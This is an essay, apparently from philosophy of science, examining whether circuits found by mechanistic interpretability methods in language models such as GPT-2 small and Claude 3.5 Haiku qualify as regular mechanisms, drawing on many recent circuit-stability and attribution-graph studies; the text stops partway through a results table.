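*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model. GPT-2 small uses it to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object.

The prompts came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Performance was measured as the score of the right name minus the score of the other name. Across 100,000 prompts, this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. The contrasting prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice and no answer was clearly right.

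The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Its main part works in three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads detect that the name has already occurred.
2. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads use this information to reduce the attention that later heads give to "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

Wang and colleagues tested the third step separately. They calculated what a name-mover head would write if it attended to a single name, and that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time. For an average head, the figure was below 20%.

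Some of the other heads have a less clear role in the mechanism. Two heads lower the right name's score, which may limit the model's loss when it makes a confident mistake. Backup name-mover heads don't normally move the name to the output, but they begin to do so when researchers disable the usual name movers.

Wang and colleagues include the backup heads in the circuit. These are a stranger case than the second kidney, because both kidneys filter blood all the time, while backup heads contribute little to how the model completes ordinary sentences and take over when other heads are damaged. They are essential only if the phenomenon to be explained is that the model goes on completing sentences after damage, and the experimenters caused the only damage in question.

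The MLP layers raise the opposite problem. The model could still do the task well when Wang and colleagues disabled any one MLP layer other than the first, but it could not do the task at all when they disabled every MLP layer after the first. They nevertheless left the MLP layers out of the circuit and let them run as usual, in effect treating them as a background condition, like the heartbeat in Craver's memory task. Craver had at least an experimental reason for treating the heartbeat this way, whereas Wang and colleagues left out the MLP layers because they had decided to study attention heads.

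### What the choice of prompts settles

The procedure for finding a circuit corresponds fairly closely to the definition that Machamer, Darden and Craver gave in 2000.

| Finding a circuit | Describing a mechanism |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Phenomenon |
| What the prompts have in common | Start-up conditions |
| Output measure | Finish conditions |
| Patching | Intervention |
| Averaging over prompts | Regularity |

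This correspondence is an interpretation, and Wang and colleagues don't describe their work in these terms. Barez and colleagues come close to two parts of it when they note that researchers define a capability by a set of prompts that exercise it, and combine scores across prompts to reduce the noise from individual examples.

The contrasting prompts have no obvious counterpart in the 2000 definition, but they do much to separate a mechanism from its background. Wang and colleagues disabled a head by replacing its value with its average over the contrasting prompts, which removes what varies among those prompts and keeps what stays the same. Both sets of prompts have the same grammar, so a head that responded only to grammar would behave the same way in both, and replacing its value would change nothing.

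Andersen's argument from recurrence could not easily exclude constant background conditions such as gravity. Patching excludes them because it picks out only what differs between two kinds of run, but the resulting circuit then depends on which two kinds are contrasted. Wang and colleagues considered averaging over ordinary prompts for the task instead, but rejected this because all of those prompts repeat a name. The average would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, so the heads that detect the repetition might have seemed to do nothing.

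What belongs in the explanation depends on the question, as in Glennan's account of Antietam. For a neural network, researchers set the question by choosing contrasting prompts, then use experiments to determine which parts of the network belong in the explanation.

Averaging has a separate effect. In the simplest case, a connection's score is

score = (effect on prompt 1 + effect on prompt 2 + … + effect on prompt n) / n

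A connection that raises the measure by 3 on one prompt in a thousand, and does nothing on the rest, averages 0.003 and falls below any likely threshold. One that raises the measure by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half averages zero. Haklay and colleagues found that effects also cancel within single prompts, between different positions in the text. When they prevented this in the indirect-object task, about 17% of the highest-ranked 1% of connections changed, compared with about 4% when they used a different sample of prompts.

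A circuit found by averaging over prompts has to consist of connections that act in much the same way on many of them. The method would miss a one-off causal chain even if the network contained one, so its results don't support the view that mechanisms must recur. To find one-off chains, researchers have to trace a graph for one prompt at a time.

The choice of prompts can also hide unreliability. In the example about wars, Haklay and colleagues used only prompts that the model had completed correctly. This is reasonable for learning how the model succeeds, but it can't show how often the model fails. Similarly, a physiologist who recorded only the impulses that released transmitter would not discover that most impulses release none.

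### Regular over which prompts, and at which link?

A network computes the same token scores every time it is given the same prompt, although a chatbot may then choose randomly among the likely tokens. Regularity across runs of one prompt is therefore guaranteed, so anyone who requires a network's mechanisms to be regular must mean regular across different prompts, and has to specify which ones.

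This also settles for networks whether hidden regularities explain every failure, a question Bogen left open for synapses. If a network succeeds on one prompt and fails on another, some difference between the prompts must explain it, because nothing else was different. That difference can still be hard to find.

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 indirect-object prompts involving eight objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gives "the keys" to someone, but on only 19 of the other 255. In repeats with other random samples, it failed on at least 75% of the keys prompts each time. They also found a pattern of internal values that was strong on the keys prompts and almost absent on the others. Removing this pattern, which looked like the cause of the failures, did not help, and accuracy on the keys prompts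 went from 6.7% to 4.4%.

These failures don't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues' figure of 99.3%, because the two groups used different measures. Wang and colleagues compared the scores of the two names. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted a success only if the first word the model produced was the right name. Wang and colleagues' model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, so it could often produce another word instead. A model that continues "John gave the keys to" with "the" fails the stricter test even if it scores "Mary" far above "John".

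| What counts as success | Prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right name scores above the other name | 100,000 from Wang and colleagues' templates | 99.3% |
| Right name is the first word produced | All 300 of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's | 79.7% |
| Right name is the first word produced | The 45 about keys | 6.7% |
| Right name is the first word produced | The other 255 | 92.5% |

Whether the model completes these sentences "always or for the most part" therefore depends on both the prompts and the finish condition. A defender of the 2000 definition could say that the start-up conditions are not met when the object is a set of keys, just as they are not met when a synapse is too cold. But we know why cold matters to a synapse, and if we excluded every troublesome object without knowing why it caused trouble, any mechanism would count as regular.

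Andersen's taxonomy suggests the better question of where the sequence breaks down. If the duplicate-token heads don't respond to the second "John", the mechanism fails at triggering. If all 26 heads work as usual but other components raise the score of "the" even more, every step works and only the outcome fails. Recording the heads on prompts about keys would distinguish these cases, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi recorded the stream at one layer, which isn't enough.

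Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found a different kind of failure. They kept the indirect-object circuit, replaced everything outside it with values from a corrupted prompt, and compared the result with the full model on a million pairs of prompts. In one prompt, Tiffany and Sean go to the house and Sean gives a basketball to someone. The full model's top answer is "Tiffany", while the circuit's is "them".

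Of the ten worst pairs, four involve a kiss, two a necklace and four a basketball. The circuit's top answer is right in only two of the ten. The two researchers suspect that some components outside the circuit become active only when the object is romantic, but this doesn't obviously explain the basketball pairs. Alternatively, the corrupted values may have pushed the circuit towards wrong answers. In half of these pairs, the corrupted prompt has Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel give a drink to someone, and "them" would sensibly finish that prompt.

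Their test was also harder than the original because they allowed the corrupted prompt to mention a different place and object. When they kept these the same, the average gap between circuit and model fell from 5.15 to 0.59, where zero means identical predictions. But the worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations from the average, on a prompt that looked ordinary. A circuit for the task about years did much better, matching the model's top answer even in its ten worst cases.

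In the keys example, the phenomenon doesn't occur, as when an impulse releases no transmitter. The full model answers "Tiffany" in the basketball example, so the phenomenon occurs, but the supposed mechanism can't produce it alone. The model's success rate would not reveal this problem. Krickel's backward comparison comes closer to revealing it, because it concerns how many instances of a phenomenon come from a given mechanism. The basketball prompts could involve a second mechanism, or the circuit could be missing some of its parts. To tell which, researchers would have to find the other components and check whether they also contribute when John gives Mary a drink.

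### Philosophers on interpretability

Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking a behaviour into functions, locating the parts responsible and manipulating them. They say researchers have to find "robust patterns" behind a system's behaviour, and that such work lets them recognise the curve circuit as distinct from the network around it. This is close to Andersen's claim that recurrence distinguishes a mechanism from its surroundings.

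Olah and colleagues worried that the supposed curve detectors might respond only to a few particular curved objects. They tested the neurons on artificial curves with various fills and colours, and the neurons still responded, which established how widely the behaviour recurs. They then set the parameters of a new network by hand, following their description of the circuit. The new network behaved much like the original, which showed that the parts they had described were enough to produce the behaviour.

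Kästner and Crook accept that other methods can explain particular outputs, but they want general explanations mainly because they think safety requires knowing how a system will respond to inputs nobody has tried. DesAutels gave a similar practical reason for keeping regularity in the definition of a mechanism. This is a good reason to look for mechanisms that recur, but it doesn't show that a chain that occurs on only one prompt isn't a mechanism.

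Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, write that mechanistic explanations show how regularities "emerge from causal structure". That agrees with Andersen's view that mechanisms explain regularities. But they also say that the search for a mechanism begins with a phenomenon, which may be a single event, so their account is compatible with both sides.

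Williams and colleagues also reject the assumption that a network has one true set of parts. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to break a network's internal values into simpler features, and its settings determine whether they get a few broad features or many narrow ones. Many researchers regard this as a defect. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is correct, and that a good division helps people understand, predict and change what the network does. This is a reasonable answer to the question of how finely to divide a network, though it makes the parts of a mechanism depend partly on what researchers want to do.

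Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of the field combines elements of Salmon's and Machamer's accounts. They require an explanation to give a continuous causal chain with no unexplained gaps, and they contrast this with explanation by general laws or statistical relevance. A chain that occurs only once could meet this requirement.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness relative to a distribution of data. An explanation is faithful to a model to the extent that the internal values it predicts match the model's own on inputs from that distribution. An account of the indirect-object task might therefore be faithful over sentences about drinks but not over sentences about basketballs. The definition allows a distribution with only one prompt. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi think explanations need to show how networks generalise to inputs they were not trained on, and one prompt can't show much about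 that. Andersen took a similar view of explaining how neurons fire.

The choice of prompts would matter less if every reasonable set led to the same circuit. Makou and colleagues observe that people speak of "the" indirect-object circuit as if each task had exactly one, but they doubt that it does.

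## Whether circuits recur when the data change: experiments since 2025

Researchers can test whether a circuit recurs by drawing new prompts for the same task, searching for the circuit again and comparing the results.

Most of these studies compare circuits with the Jaccard index:

J = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one of them

Suppose two circuits have 100 connections each and share 60. Together they contain 140 different connections, so the index is 60/140, or about 0.43, although each circuit shares 60% of its connections with the other. Two circuits of 100 connections chosen at random from 2,000 would share about five, giving an index of 5/195, or about 0.03. The index also falls when circuits differ in size. If a circuit of 100 connections contains every connection in a circuit of 50, the index is only 0.5.

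### Drawing the prompts again

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first measured how much the effect of patching a single connection in GPT-2 small varied from prompt to prompt. When they patched each connection separately, without the usual approximations, the standard deviation was often close to half the mean. With attribution patching, a faster approximation, it often exceeded the mean. So some of the variation comes from the model, and attribution patching adds more.

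This variation doesn't by itself stop a circuit from recurring, since a connection could matter on every prompt but more on some than on others. Averaging also removes most of it. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 1,000 prompts has a typical error of 0.5/√1000, or about 1.6% of the mean. But if many connections score close to the threshold for inclusion, small errors are enough to move some of them into or out of the circuit.

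Méloux and colleagues then looked for whole circuits on three tasks, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model from Meta with about a billion parameters. In one test they made 100 new sets of prompts by picking at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, so each new set left out about 37% of the original prompts.

| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Prompts on which circuit and model disagreed |
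|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the original set | 0.561 | 44% |
| New sets of prompts of the same general kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Prompts reworded | 0.799 | 15% |

Resampling changed the circuits more than rewording did, which suggests that an uneven sample disturbs the search more than new wording does. But the last column gives reason for caution, because many of the circuits found after resampling explained the model poorly, whether or not they recurred. Some circuits were also tiny. Those for the indirect-object task in one of the Llama models had 3 to 12 connections, and two circuits of seven connections that share five score only 5/9, or 0.56.

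Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to how a connection's effect is approximated. The usual method moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps. At each step it measures how sensitive the output is to the connection's value, and it then multiplies the average sensitivity by the total change in that value. This treats the value as if it changed equally at every step. If the value rises by 9 in a first step with sensitivity 1, and by 1 in a second step with sensitivity 3, the effect should be 9 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 12. The usual method multiplies the total change of 10 by the average sensitivity of 2 and gives 20. Their method, CEAP, weights each sensitivity by the change in value at that step.

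Researchers tested CEAP on three tasks and four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000. The circuits found with CEAP overlapped across samples at least as much as those from the usual method, and were about as faithful to the model.

Other results also suggest that the search causes some of the instability. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image classifiers, circuits became steadily more stable as the researchers used more images. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes searches for whole attention heads and MLP layers instead of single connections, and the results from three random seeds scored 0.80 to 0.92 across several model families. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), circuits for telling living from non-living things mostly survived a change to a smaller, stricter set of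 prompts in all four models. But the researchers searched only on prompts that the models answered by a wide margin, which probably helped.

On this reading, a model may have one stable mechanism that researchers outline slightly differently each time. Méloux and colleagues can't rule that out. They accept that unstable results fit the view that there is no single correct circuit but don't prove it.

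### Several circuits that do the same job

In a small enough network, researchers can avoid search errors by testing every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then tested each circuit with the rest of the network removed. Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly, and each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

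A circuit that can do a job alone doesn't necessarily do it in the intact network, so the researchers also intervened on the intact network to see where it carried out two possible procedures for computing XOR. Of the ways of matching a procedure to the neurons, 159 passed the test perfectly, including some for each procedure.

All 85 candidate circuits are present every time the network computes XOR, so we can't choose between them by recurrence, which Andersen argued separates a mechanism from the causes around it.

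The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. The median was 38 for networks with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 for those with five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. Language models have to learn a great deal, so they may have fewer alternative explanations, but nobody can list every circuit in a language model to check.

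Makou and colleagues used larger networks and a very simple task. A prompt contains a string of unrelated words, such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and the model has to continue with D. The task is the same whichever words are used, so the researchers made separate sets of prompts from words at four levels of frequency in the training text, plus a mixed set. They ran the search three times for each of the five sets in each of five research models called Pythia, which have 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

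The circuits varied a great deal, but word frequency explained little of the variation. Circuits from the same frequency level overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different levels, by 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three searches on the same kind of words. Yet a circuit from one search worked about as well on another search's prompts as on its own.

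Some connections appeared for only one set of words. When Makou and colleagues added them to the connections that all five sets shared, performance on the other sets improved 81–97% as much as on their own set, which suggests that they were not specialised for those words. Makou and colleagues also copied internal values from a run on words of one frequency into a run on words of another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied values at least 94% of the time.

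The circuits themselves are not quite interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rare words were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rare ones. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained much of what is needed for common words.

The accuracy of the shared connections alone depended on how many of the five sets of words a connection had to appear for to count as shared. Connections that appeared for all five sets recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model, but only 14% in the largest. Those that appeared for at least three sets recovered 99% or more in the four larger models. Requiring a genuine part to appear every time would therefore exclude connections that the circuit needs. But a recurring core is still better evidence than a single search, because around nine in ten of the connections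 that appeared for only one set of words also appeared in only one of the three searches.

The model may contain several mechanisms that can each produce the answer, or one mechanism for which the search finds several descriptions. Makou and colleagues think their evidence is consistent with real redundancy in the model but doesn't establish it.

Circuits can still have a practical use despite such differences. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports an experiment on Google's Gemma-2-2B in which circuits from resampled prompts scored 0.77 for one behaviour and 0.58 for another. The researchers used the circuits to build steering vectors, which they add to a model's internal values to change what it does. These vectors pointed in almost the same direction each time, which is unsurprising because each one averages over many parts of the circuit.

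Circuits that perform similarly can have different connections. Méloux and colleagues ran two versions of the search on the task about years in one Llama model, with different ways of combining the scores and different replacement values. The resulting circuits had 10 and 28 connections and shared only three (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, though these may not have been the same prompts.

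*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It compared circuits found in GPT-2 small by searches with different settings, such as the size limit and the measure of output. The circuits were more alike in structure than random circuits of the same size, but their agreement in function was only 0.015, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Makou and colleagues kept most of their settings fixed and changed the words, which may be why their circuits agreed so much better.

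### One task with several mechanisms

Wording makes a bigger difference when researchers look at each wording separately. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in a grammar task, in which the model must choose a singular or plural verb after a phrase such as "The book on the table". The prompts followed several sentence templates, which fell into two groups in GPT-2 small. The model's circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common between groups.

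This seems to conflict with the finding that circuits changed fairly little when Méloux and colleagues reworded their prompts. But they didn't reword the prompts for the grammar task. They also compared circuits averaged over sets of prompts, and an average over several templates can stay much the same even if each template has its own circuit.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed directly that averaging can merge mechanisms. They searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using an equal mixture of two unrelated tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box. They scored circuits on a scale where 1 means the circuit matches the full model and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

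| Prompts used in the search | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Only 2% of the mixed circuit's connections were missing from both single-task circuits, so it was mostly a combination of the two. Someone who saw only the bottom row might mistake adding numbers and remembering boxes for one process. Comparing all broken windows, whether baseballs or burglars broke them, leads to the same kind of mistake.

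A circuit can fail to transfer between versions of what people regard as one task. Rai and colleagues wrote versions of four tasks that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found with one version worked on another. Across three models, they tested 136 pairs of versions. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that version and 0.27 when the model had to recall the eighth.

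The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. Transfer in one direction is harder to interpret. A circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for two numbers didn't work for three. One could describe this as a single mechanism with an optional part or as two overlapping mechanisms. The Jaccard index doesn't help much, since its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for those that transferred one way.

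Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. Every task would then have exactly one circuit, but only by definition. In the same way, the textbook mechanism would explain all neurotransmitter release if we counted only the release it produces. The suggestion is more useful as advice to sort prompts by what happens inside the model before averaging over them.

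Rai and colleagues grouped prompts by which connections mattered on each one. They gave the program the number of groups to make, but not which version each prompt came from. The program separated the two versions in all seven of the clearest cases. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more distinct than random ones. So the method can reveal large differences between mechanisms, but it doesn't yet settle the doubtful cases.

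### Parts that recur in every task

A part that recurs throughout a task may also recur in every other task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, checked for this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of six tasks, they selected the most important tenth of the components on each of 1,000 prompts, and defined the task's circuit as the components selected on at least half of the prompts. They did this first with attention heads and whole MLP layers, then with individual MLP neurons.

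| | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's components that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by disabling the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The heads and layers recurred from prompt to prompt, but they had little to do with any particular task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers. Patching excludes background conditions that stay constant between the clean and corrupted runs, but it doesn't exclude these layers, because an MLP layer can carry different information in the two runs for every task. Researchers therefore also need to compare tasks.

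The neurons were specific to their tasks but seldom recurred. If a mechanism has to recur, whether one of these models has a mechanism for addition may depend on whether we describe the model in terms of layers or neurons. Li and Subramani suggest that the shared layers may be general-purpose machinery that helps a model solve many kinds of problem. If so, the layers are still worth studying, but they don't explain what distinguishes addition from other tasks.

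The study also strongly supports those who blame the search, because the choice of search method made more difference than the choice of task. The circuits that Li and Subramani's two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23 for heads and layers, while circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks scored 0.56.

### Recurrence and success on new problems

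DesAutels wanted mechanisms to be regular partly because regular mechanisms support predictions. Sun (2025) tested a similar idea in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, asking whether a model performs more reliably when it uses the same circuit throughout a task. Sun gave Gemma-2-2B addition problems with every combination of one to eight digits in each number, which makes 64 kinds of problem. For each kind, Sun ranked all the connections by importance, then compared the rankings. This avoids having to decide which connections are in the circuit.

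The order of the numbers doesn't affect a sum, so a model that had learned this could treat 12,345 + 67 and 67 + 12,345 alike. But the rankings differed depending on whether the longer number came first or second. For some lengths, reversing the order changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

The number of mechanisms for addition depends on how similar two rankings must be to count as the same mechanism. If the threshold is a correlation of 0.4, all 64 kinds of problem form one group. At 0.6 they form about five groups, and as the threshold approaches 1, each kind forms its own group. We would expect this from Krickel's account of types. Sun's choices partly determine the number of groups, but not the differences in accuracy.

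Whether a change of circuit is a bad sign seems to depend on whether the problem has changed too. Sun also gave the model phi-1.5 logical expressions such as "not (True)". When "not" is the only operator, brackets never affect the answer, but the model used a different circuit when Sun added them, and its accuracy fell by 40%. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the answer, so a different circuit makes sense. The model did use one, and its accuracy held up much better.

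These results are correlations from few tasks. Sun also asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to judge whether statements about sport were true. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, they were more accurate, and the rankings from five random subsets of the questions were more alike. Because the subsets were random, the greater similarity shows that the rankings varied less from sample to sample, but not that the models used one procedure for different kinds of question.

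Gemma-2-9B has 9 billion parameters, slightly more than the largest model Rai and colleagues used, and most of the other experiments used models with 4 billion or fewer. Some results suggest that circuits become harder to identify consistently as models grow. Méloux and colleagues found them less stable in the Llama models than in the smaller GPT-2. In the Pythia models, the connections common to all five sets of words recovered much less of the accuracy at 1.4 billion parameters than at 70 million. But the connections that appeared for only one set transferred better to the others in the largest model than in the smallest, so the circuits looked less alike even though their parts were more interchangeable.

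## Explaining a single output: one-off chains inside a network, since 2025

Averaging over prompts hides any causal chain that occurs on only one of them. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing how a language model arrives at one output for one prompt. They call the resulting trace an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model.

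### From a prompt to a graph

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so a chain of neurons would be hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a more readable network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers. It consists of features, which are usually inactive and often respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer and all later ones. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

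The procedure then has five steps:

1. **Replace.** Researchers put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers, which gives them a replacement model.
2. **Adapt.** They run the original model on the prompt, copy its attention patterns, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original's. On this prompt, the adapted model now produces exactly the same output as the original.
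3. **Draw.** The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. An edge records how much one node directly adds to another or subtracts from it.
4. **Prune.** They remove nodes and edges that have little influence on the output, and group similar features by hand.
5. **Test.** They suppress or strengthen features in the original model and measure what else changes.

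For two features, the edge is a simple product:

edge = activity of the first feature × strength of its connection to the second

If a Texas feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of strength 1.5 to an Austin feature, the edge between them is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The Austin feature's total input is the sum of all the edges that lead to it.

Pruning again depends on a threshold. One of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs has 236 nodes at a loose threshold, 55 at the default and 27 at a strict one. Their score for how completely the graph explains its important nodes falls from 0.87 to 0.70 to 0.58.

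The tests in the original model matter because the replacement model may reach the right output through different steps. Without the error terms, it often gives a different output. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement matched the original's output on only 50% of test prompts. Even with the error terms, the steps may differ. On a prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but if the original model does repeat the step, the graph leaves out real links.

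### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first identifies the state or has memorised a similar sentence.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that favour naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features both activate features that favour the output "Austin". A direct path from Dallas to Austin operates alongside this two-step route. The researchers then tested the graph in the original model.

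| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the features for "capital" | Features that favour naming a capital weaken, but Texas features barely change |
| Suppress the features that favour naming a capital | The model gives a word that isn't a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California ones | The model answers "Sacramento" |

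The California features came from a second prompt, which mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. Replacing the Texas features with these is the most persuasive of the tests. To suppress a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its original value, but a transcoder feature never falls below zero by itself. This would count against the suppression tests under Craver and colleagues' matching condition, which requires experiments to keep a component's activity within its ordinary range. The replacement instead uses a representation that the model forms on other prompts, and it changes the answer to California's capital.

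Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. Even these graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They call their examples "existence proofs", meaning that a mechanism operates in a certain context, but they can't guarantee that it operates elsewhere.

Copying the attention patterns also means that the graph doesn't show why information moved from one position to another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", but it didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

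### Does the graph describe a mechanism?

A one-off chain inside a network can meet Glennan's conditions for an ephemeral mechanism, provided that each link behaves in a general way. The connection between two features has the same strength on every prompt when one affects the other directly through the residual stream, but its strength depends on the prompt when attention carries the effect. The California experiment supports the broader generalisation that changing the state changes the capital.

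The same link can also appear in very different chains. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and that makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Lindsey and colleagues found this feature active in a table of astronomical measurements, a table of costs and an academic citation. In the citation, the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the model's answer changed to 1998.

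The parts of an attribution graph already belong to recurring kinds. A transcoder learns features that help it imitate the model across a large collection of texts, and researchers label a feature by reading many passages that activate it. Something that happened on only one prompt would probably have no feature and would end up in an error term, which nobody can interpret. For instance, when Ameisen and colleagues traced a request in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. So the method can reveal an unrepeated chain if its links are of familiar kinds, as Glennan requires, but it would be of little use if the links were also unique.

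Glennan also accepts links that have never occurred, like the one between eating a kilogram of uranium and dying. Ameisen and colleagues have a practical reason to be stricter. Millions of features share one residual stream, so strong connections exist between features that are never active together, and these have no effect on what the model does. To filter them out, the researchers adjust each connection by how the two features behave in real texts:

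adjusted connection = connection × average(first activity × second activity) / average(second activity)

If the two features never coincide, the result is zero. The filter therefore requires actual recurrence, whereas Glennan would accept possible recurrence. The filter can also make very weak connections look important.

Andersen goes further and requires the whole chain to belong to a recurring type. The Dallas chain probably does, because the Oakland prompt produces a matching graph, with California and Sacramento in place of Texas and Austin. The route from a city to its state to the state's capital therefore has at least two instances. But the exact set of features active on the Dallas prompt may never occur on another. A chain traced on only one prompt may still recur on others, but the trace doesn't show how widely.

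### Rerunning a prompt

A researcher can repeat the Dallas run any number of times, unlike the accident in which a truck hit Roland Barthes. The chain will stay the same as long as the model and prompt do.

This satisfies a literal reading of Andersen's 2012 requirement that a sequence actually happen more than once, but so would any other computation in a network. She also wanted recurrence to separate a mechanism from its surroundings, which exact repeats can't do because the surroundings stay the same too. For example, whatever the model does with the irrelevant word "Fact" recurs just as exactly as the step from Dallas to Texas.

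| What the researcher runs | What varies | What the run can show |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt | Nothing | That the first result wasn't an accident of sampling or recording |
| The same prompt with one internal value changed | That value and whatever depends on it | What made a difference on this prompt |
| A new prompt | The wording or the subject | Whether the chain occurs elsewhere |

A historian can't do the second kind of run. We can only infer what would have happened to Barthes if the truck had been slower, but we can run Haiku without its Texas features and see what it answers. For networks at least, this weakens Andersen's claim that a single occurrence can't show which causes belong together. The experimenter still has to decide how weak a cause to include and how finely to describe it.

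Only the third kind of run gives evidence that a chain recurs across cases. A hundred runs of one prompt are still a sample of one prompt. If a chain appears on all of 100 randomly chosen prompts of some sort, we can be 95% confident that it appears on at least 97% of prompts of that sort.

A chatbot's full reply is harder to repeat, because one randomly chosen word can change everything after it. Attribution graphs avoid this problem by explaining one token at a time, given the text before it. Rerunning also requires access to the model. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have rebuilt the method, and that one library supports models with public parameters, such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, so outsiders can repeat and alter runs of those models.

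### Families of prompts

If researchers trace enough prompts separately, they can look for types among the results instead of assuming them in advance. Franco, Rohr and colleagues did this for the indirect-object task in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026). They wrote 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. In the example where John gives Mary a drink, one order begins "When Mary and John", with the recipient first, and the other begins "When John and Mary".

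Their method, ACC++, needs only one ordinary run per prompt and no replacement model. It starts from the components that directly raise the score of the right name. To find what made each attention head among them attend to a particular word, it removes earlier contributions one at a time, largest first, until the head's attention to that word falls below a threshold. The removed contributions become links in the chain, and the method repeats the process further back. ACC++ thus explains the attention that attribution graphs treat as given, but unlike those graphs, it doesn't trace what made an MLP layer produce its contribution.

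Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for each prompt that a model answered correctly, measured how much each pair of circuits differed (1 minus the Jaccard index), and repeatedly merged the most similar groups.

| Model | Average links per circuit | How the circuits grouped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 154 | Two clear families, one for each order of the names |
| Pythia-160M | 147 | Many smaller families, mostly by wording |
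| Gemma-2-2B | 215 | No clean division by either |

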